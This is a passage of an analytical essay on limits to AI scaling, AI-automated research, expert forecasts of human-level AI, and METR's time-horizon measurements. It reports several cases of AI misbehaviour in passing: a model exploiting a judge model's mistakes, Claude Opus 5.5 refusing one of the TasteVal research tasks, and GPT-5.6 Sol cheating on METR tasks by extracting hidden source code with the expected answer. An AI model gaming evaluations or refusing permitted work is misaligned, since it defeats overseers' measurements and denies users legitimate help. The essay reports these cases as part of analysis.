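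The main reason is US export controls, which restrict Huawei's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, and more power stations wouldn't raise that share.

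### Text and synthetic data

Developers cannot simply order more text, as they can with the other inputs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web.

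Epoch AI's 2024 figures implied that text would run short in about five years. The 2024 study drew on earlier work by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, which also placed the shortage within this decade. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI said only that public text would last until at least 2027. Outsiders cannot check how close the shortage is, because leading developers seldom publish the size of their training sets.

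Images and video could roughly double the supply of training data. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which gives a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens. This total doesn't measure how much the data would improve a model, and the benefit may vary by subject. For example, a model might learn a lot about physics from video without getting better at law.

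Developers can also train on the same data several times, though a model learns less from the tenth pass than from the first, and eventually it mostly memorises. The optimistic end of Epoch AI's range depends heavily on this repetition. Epoch's worked example starts with 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, doubles them by 2030, discards 80% as poor quality, and uses the rest ten times, for a total of a little over 20 quadrillion. Without the repetition, the total falls to about 2 quadrillion. Because the Chinchilla rule makes the model grow along with the data, a tenfold cut in data means a hundredfold cut in the largest run, from about 2 × 10³² FLOP to 2 × 10³⁰, which would still be enough for the 2030 forecast.

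Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, could in principle remove the data limit. But a model has nothing new to learn from its own ordinary output, and *From AGI to ASI* cites evidence that training on such output over several generations makes models stagnate or get worse. The usual remedy is to use extra compute on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. The next model then learns to produce answers of that quality directly. AlphaZero improved at chess this way, by learning from the moves its own search found.

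Epoch AI estimated how much compute a developer might need to generate pretraining data with an existing model. Suppose the developer wants to train a new model with ten times the compute used for the old one. Ten times as much reasoning raises the old model's output to about the quality expected from the new one. Generating a token normally takes about 2 operations per parameter, so with ten times the reasoning it takes about 20. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, but the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training on a token takes about 19 operations per parameter of the old model. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total.

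With compute growing fivefold a year, developers could double the compute they use in order to generate training data. It is much less clear that this method would work in every subject. A developer can discard a program that fails its tests or a proof that a computer rejects, but no comparable check exists for a history essay. If the filter for bad examples makes mistakes, more compute eventually stops improving the data.

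### Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs less text, but it needs tasks to practise on and a way to score the attempts. Demand for both is rising quickly. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the later stages of training, which often use artificial RL tasks, have begun to use as much training compute as pretraining, or more.

Software can generate some training tasks almost without limit. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a vast set of automatically generated games, in which much of the difficulty came from other agents that kept improving. More compute allows more of this kind of practice, as long as the simulation is good enough. Simulations of a chemical plant or a company are much harder to trust, and more compute doesn't shorten real-world tests such as drug trials.

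Graders are probably the tighter limit. When software cannot check an answer, a developer has to pay experts to grade it, which is slow, or use another model as the judge, which can reward the trained model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. The DeepMind researchers call this the "evaluation problem" and consider it unsolved, especially for systems better than the people checking them.

There is no good estimate of how fast the supply of tasks and graders is growing or when it will run out. Epoch AI's trends page covers chips, compute and training costs, but not tasks or graders. Graders are already scarce for work without a clear right answer, where the evidence for scaling is also weakest. This limit bears most directly on the broad reading, because a developer could have plenty of chips and electricity and still be unable to train a model to manage people well.

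### Money

Capital spending on AI has grown very fast. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, would spend nearly $700 billion that year and that even this would not meet demand. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $740 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for the hyperscalers in 2027. Epoch AI's short-term record is good, since it predicted $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and the companies spent $156.1 billion.

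Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October 2026. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not a forecast of AI investment. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. They can keep investing by borrowing or drawing on savings, but only as long as lenders and shareholders expect the investment to pay off.

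There are decent reasons to expect that growth might continue. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the industry's capacity to supply them was growing three- to fourfold. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

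Spending on AI is already close to 1% of world output, which makes rapid growth hard to sustain. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep compute growing fourfold annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Money could therefore become the main limit on compute around 2028, although flat spending would still add many chips each year.

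### What another thousandfold would take

These growth rates make it possible to estimate when a training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's could happen, and what it would need. Such a run would use 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the original Chinchilla constants, an increase of that size removes about two-thirds of the loss that scaling can remove. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Training compute grows fivefold a year from July 2025.
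- The run lasts 180 days. An H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and training makes use of 40% of that.
- Hardware and buildings cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent in mid-2026, as at New Carlisle. The price then improves 1.49-fold a year for three years, as chip prices have, to about $15,000.
- Each H100-equivalent needs 1.6 kilowatts in mid-2026, also as at New Carlisle. Efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year for three years, its long-run rate, which brings this down to 0.75 kilowatts.

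A thousandfold increase then takes 4.3 years, which puts the run in late 2029. Each H100-equivalent performs about 1.24 × 10²² operations in 180 days, so the developer needs about 40 million of them. The hardware costs about $600 billion and draws 30 GW, around 6% of the average power the United States generated in 2023.

The run would cost much less than the hardware, because the developer could use the chips for other work afterwards. If the chips last five years, the run's share of the hardware cost is a tenth, or $60 billion. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $11 billion, for a total of about $71 billion. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, so $71 billion for one run in 2029 is not absurd.

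Epoch AI's own figures are similar. Its 2025 report estimated that a cluster able to train a 10²⁹ FLOP model would cost more than $100 billion, which implies that one five times larger would cost over $500 billion. Its 2024 study implies a power requirement of about 15 GW instead of 30 GW, mainly because it assumed larger gains in efficiency. A run lasting a full year would also halve the hardware and power needed.

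The growth rate matters more than any of these details:

| Annual growth in training compute | Years for a thousandfold increase | Date, counting from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 | Late 2029 |
| 4-fold | 5.0 | Mid-2030 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | Late 2031 |
| 2.5-fold, the growth rate of new chip capacity | 7.5 | Early 2033 |

In the faster rows, developers would have to link many sites. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Meta's planned Hyperion data centre should have only 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and the run would need about eleven sites of that size. Linking them is a hard engineering problem, though Google has reportedly already trained a model across several data centres.

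If a second thousandfold increase in computing power took another 4.3 years, and computing power per dollar kept improving at the same rate, the hardware would cost about 180 times as much as for the first. That is roughly $110 trillion, about a year of world output. Developers can therefore probably afford one more increase on the scale of the past several years, but not two in a row at the same pace. If human-level AI needs more than that, most of the remaining progress will have to come from better algorithms, or from an economy that AI has already made much larger.

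## Whether AI systems can supply the missing ideas themselves

If human-level AI needs better algorithms than developers have now, somebody has to find them. On the indirect reading of "scaling alone", scaled-up AI systems will do so:

1. Scaling today's methods will produce systems good enough to do most AI research.
2. That research will find whatever today's methods lack.
3. Progress will then depend much less on human insight, so it can continue without a human breakthrough.

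Many critics of scaling already accept something like the second premise. LeCun and Silver are pursuing other methods, which makes sense only if research can make those methods work. The first premise is more controversial. A system that cannot learn on the job may be a poor researcher for that reason, but the premise is not circular, because researchers can work out how to build an ability they lack, as aircraft engineers do with flight. Claude did much of the hardest work on the Riemann proof despite having no lasting memory of the human kind.

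### From writing code to choosing directions

AI research includes writing code, running experiments and choosing what to work on. In research on continual learning, for example, programmers write and debug the software that updates a model's weights. Experimenters decide which versions to compare, when to abandon one, and whether an improvement is real or luck. Somebody also has to decide whether continual learning is worth studying, and whether changing the weights is more promising than improving note-taking. Researchers call good judgement about experiments and directions "research taste".

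Automation has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Research has certainly not become 45 times faster. When code is easier to produce, people write more of it, including code for experiments that were not worth the trouble before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant code would only double the researcher's output, unless extra code could replace some of the thinking. Anthropic also has a financial interest in showing fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the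 core of the business plan.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's overall research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To "lead" a task, the AI must do most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude was not fully autonomous in any category.

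The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating itself. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a small improvement can push many kinds of task past the threshold at once if they were all just below it. The share of work handed over doesn't measure the time saved, which may be small if people still do the slowest parts.

Evidence on how well AI systems choose what to do next is more limited, and it is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic also published TASTE, a test made up of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Models agreed with experienced researchers' preferences about 60% of the time, compared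 with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Neither test shows whose choices would have led to better results.

### Testing models against human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the results of models and human experts on eight research tasks, in areas such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed experiments in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, used the same coding model, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

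The main measure is compute efficiency. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the chip time is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between the eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them.

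The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Recent models seem to have improved mainly at reaching a good result quickly.

The most relevant finding for the indirect reading is that none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had a component new to the research literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. A 40-hour task on one chip is probably a poor test of whether models or experts can find a missing idea.

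TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, and it normally supplies a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement wasn't luck, whereas the strongest experts measured how much results varied between runs at the start.

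### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether AI development has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees.

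METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models.

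METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

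The result still deserves more weight than Anthropic's own figures, because METR took no payment and not everyone in the field had expected the finding. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

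All this concerns abilities that benchmarks can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A company could work twice as fast on well-specified tasks without getting closer to a new idea.

### Why faster thinking may not be enough

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI makes them ten times as fast but they have the same number of chips, they may wait longer to run their experiments. Even in Anthropic's most advanced scenario for self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only compute would limit how fast progress goes.

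Economists study this problem with a production function, which gives the output from each combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K the compute for experiments, L the research labour of people and AI together, and γ the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Better planning can make up for missing experiments fairly well if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

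Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 and have equal weight, so research effort also starts at 1. AI then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed. If substitution is easy (σ = 2, so ρ = ½), effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. If substitution is hard (σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1), effort rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. When σ = 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

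| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 (hard substitution) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

If researchers can't easily substitute for computing power, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the pace of progress. This is a serious objection to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

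Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave σ = 2.58, meaning that compute and labour easily substitute for each other. But experiments near the frontier need more compute as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all.

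The data aren't enough to show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and the companies seldom publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

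One reply to the objection is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But they reveal less about ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Researchers would need large experiments to recognise the value of a missing idea of that kind.

A better reply is that AI can also choose experiments more carefully, which has the same effect as having more compute. If TasteVal's factor of 2.3 carried over to frontier research, K in the formula would rise from 1 to 2.3. In the hard case, ten times the labour would raise research effort to about 3.7 instead of 1.8, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4.6. The factor may well not carry over, since TasteVal used single chips and tasks with quick feedback. The number of chips is also growing.

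METR's result suggests how much labour AI may already be adding. The calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the premise that progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half of the old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for software improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute are equally important and σ = 1, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that the increase in labour today may be nearer ten times.

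Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. That is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take about 7.4 times as much labour, but if compute grew at the same rate as labour, tripling both would be enough. By this estimate, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and Cotra's figure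 of ten is probably too high.

Economists have also estimated the returns to AI research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Progress speeds up when returns are above 1, because the gains from growing research labour then outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The overview also concludes that a software-only intelligence explosion would probably fail if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must.

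### Delay or barrier

The indirect reading requires much less than an intelligence explosion. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to find the missing idea with today's compute, and research time falls in proportion to research effort. With ten times the labour, the search would take 2.3 years if labour substitutes easily for compute and 5.5 years if it substitutes poorly. In the second case, the search could never take less than five years without more compute or better-chosen experiments, but it would still end sooner than without AI. If the indirect reading holds, a missing idea delays human-level AI but does not block it.

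The arithmetic assumes that AI can help with every part of the search. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines what happens if some tasks still require people. Research output then has a ceiling, even with unlimited compute. The ceiling depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on how well one task can substitute for another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise output at most fourfold, and AI that could do 90% would raise it at most a hundredfold.

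These ceilings are high enough that leaving ordinary tasks to people would not be enough to support the sceptic's case. The case would be stronger if the one task left to people were coming up with the right idea. AI could then test a thousand variations on existing methods in a week, but progress would still depend on a person having that idea. Claude contributed original ideas to the Riemann proof, which makes this limit less likely than it seemed a year ago. But Alpöge chose the direction of that work, and neither TasteVal nor the public part of METR's assessment tests whether an AI system can choose a direction well.

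## When researchers and executives expect human-level AI

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect human-level AI by about 2030, while the largest surveys of AI researchers have produced estimates nearer the middle of the century. The people in the table are predicting different milestones, so their dates can't be compared directly.

| Person | Role | Statement | Prediction | When, or how likely |
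|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia | Sept 2026 | AGI | Already here |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
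| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Nov 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Jan 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Perhaps 1 to 2 years, perhaps much longer |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Jan 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Oct 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2 to 3 years |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no date |
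| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs | Oct 2024 | Human-level AI | Years, if not a decade |
| Andrej Karpathy | Formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | Oct 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate, formerly of Google | Aug 2025 | AGI | 5 to 20 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner | Aug 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| Ilya Sutskever | Head of Safe Superintelligence | Nov 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
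| Ege Erdil | Co-founder of Mechanize | Nov 2026 | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |

Nearly everyone here gains something from being believed. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Musk and Zuckerberg work for companies that spend billions on AI, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Huang's company sells them chips. LeCun and Sutskever have the opposite incentive, because their start-ups make the most sense if today's methods fall short. Erdil's company builds training environments for AI agents, Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, and Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on predicting an early date. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio leads a safety nonprofit that depends on donors who share his worries. Karpathy, who was running an education start-up when he spoke, probably had the least to gain.

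Some of the statements are also old. Altman gave his to Bloomberg before reasoning models were common, and Bengio's comes from a 2023 blog post. Altman set more specific targets in October 2025, when he said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model was the intern he had wanted. That would put the company on schedule by its own judgement.

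Hassabis has moved his date closer, as Kanchwala reports, and has proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg's 65%, reported by Digg, is provisional, up from an earlier 50%. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave his estimate in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, assuming that nobody slows down. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In 2023 he gave only a 70% chance of AGI by 2040.

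### Surveys and forecasting sites

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. It also asks about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer to that question moved from 2164 to 2116.

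The two medians are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, explain that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but the survey told respondents to consider only feasibility. A better explanation is that people answer differently when they picture a list of occupations instead of a list of tasks. Sarma and colleagues also note that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A survey median is therefore a poor guide to the year, although the move towards earlier dates is probably real.

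Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two long-running questions about when AI will meet detailed criteria. For the first, a "weakly general" AI must pass a Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. For the stronger version, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answer exam questions across many subjects, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on these questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, or around 2030. The model car makes the stronger question partly a forecast about robotics, and neither question requires the system to hold down a job for six months.

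### Brain compute and benchmark scores

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast of when AI would transform the economy, based on estimates of the compute needed to train a human-level system. One estimate was the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations, assuming the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ a second. Another was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave weight to several estimates between these extremes, then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. Her median date was about 2050, and she moved it to about 2040 two years later.

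Grok 4's training run used roughly 500 times the lifetime figure, the lowest estimate, so that estimate was too low, at least for today's methods. The highest estimate is so large that it hardly constrains the forecast. The two are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the predicted date depends mostly on how a forecaster divides probability among the estimates in between.

The forecast also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that the compute needed for language models halves about every eight months. Over six years, that cuts the requirement about 500-fold, compared with about fivefold if it halves every two and a half years. One reader in Astral Codex Ten's discussion of what went wrong, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, suspects that social pressure also pushed the forecast towards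 later dates, but concedes that this is very hard to test.

Forecasters can avoid guessing about the brain by extending the trend in benchmark scores, but they must interpret percentages carefully. Todd explains that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and that he had mistakenly treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. Forecasters must also choose which part of the trend to extend. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Extending those trends predicts higher scores on similar tests, but is much less informative about when a model could run a sales team.

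### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is easier to interpret than a score. The time horizon is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster.

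Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
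3. The model attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, T the task's length for a person, h the 50% horizon, and k how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes and rarely on tasks that take them over four hours. The length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024, it has doubled about every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, as 3.6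 months, and says that models including GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a work week.

It is unclear how reliable the newest horizon estimates are. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable because the model passed nearly every task. Small choices in the analysis also matter more when horizons are this long. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

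Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as failures.

Outside analysts have mostly found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the normal variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

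Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this is no reason to expect the recent trend to slow, but it makes the early part of the curve a weaker guide to future progress.

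In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues replaced much of the old evidence and added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR has mostly estimated how long the longest tasks would take a person, because paying experts to spend weeks on each is slow and expensive. The tasks can measure the best models again, but the measurements are less certain. Huxiu had put Astra's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, compared with roughly 40 hours in a work week. Closing that gap alone would take about seven months if the horizon doubles every four months.

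### From 16 hours to a month of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its value after t months is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and d the doubling time in months. Solving for t gives the wait until a target: t = d · log₂(h/h₀). A work month is about 167 hours, so starting from 16 hours the horizon must grow 10.4-fold, which takes 3.4 doublings.

| Start | Target | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
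|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 167 hours, a work month | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 167 hours, a work month | 2.1 | 8 months (spring 2027) | 14 months (late 2027) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 2,000 hours, a work year | 5.6 | 23 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (late 2029) |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, while an error in the starting value matters much less. If the true horizon in April 2026 was 8 hours instead of 16, the date is one doubling time later.

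These dates are for 50% success. Todd notes that the best 80% horizon had reached three hours by April 2026, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length therefore took 2.4 doublings, or about ten months at the faster pace. On the same curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks would distort them. It has also found that models often fail the same tasks every time. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell in advance which tasks suit the model could therefore get much better than 50% reliability.

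A one-month horizon would still not amount to human-level AI, for several reasons that METR itself gives. Its human testers come to each task without context, like a new contractor, and someone who knows the project would often finish much sooner. The tasks cover a small part of human work, and horizons in other fields may be many times longer or shorter. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer cannot score. The models did substantially worse when METR judged whole pieces of work instead of running automatic tests.

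The November update tested some of that messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing evaluations is part of AI research, and the fastest forecasts depend on AI doing that research well. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common habit of posting the chart as though it showed when models would replace office workers.

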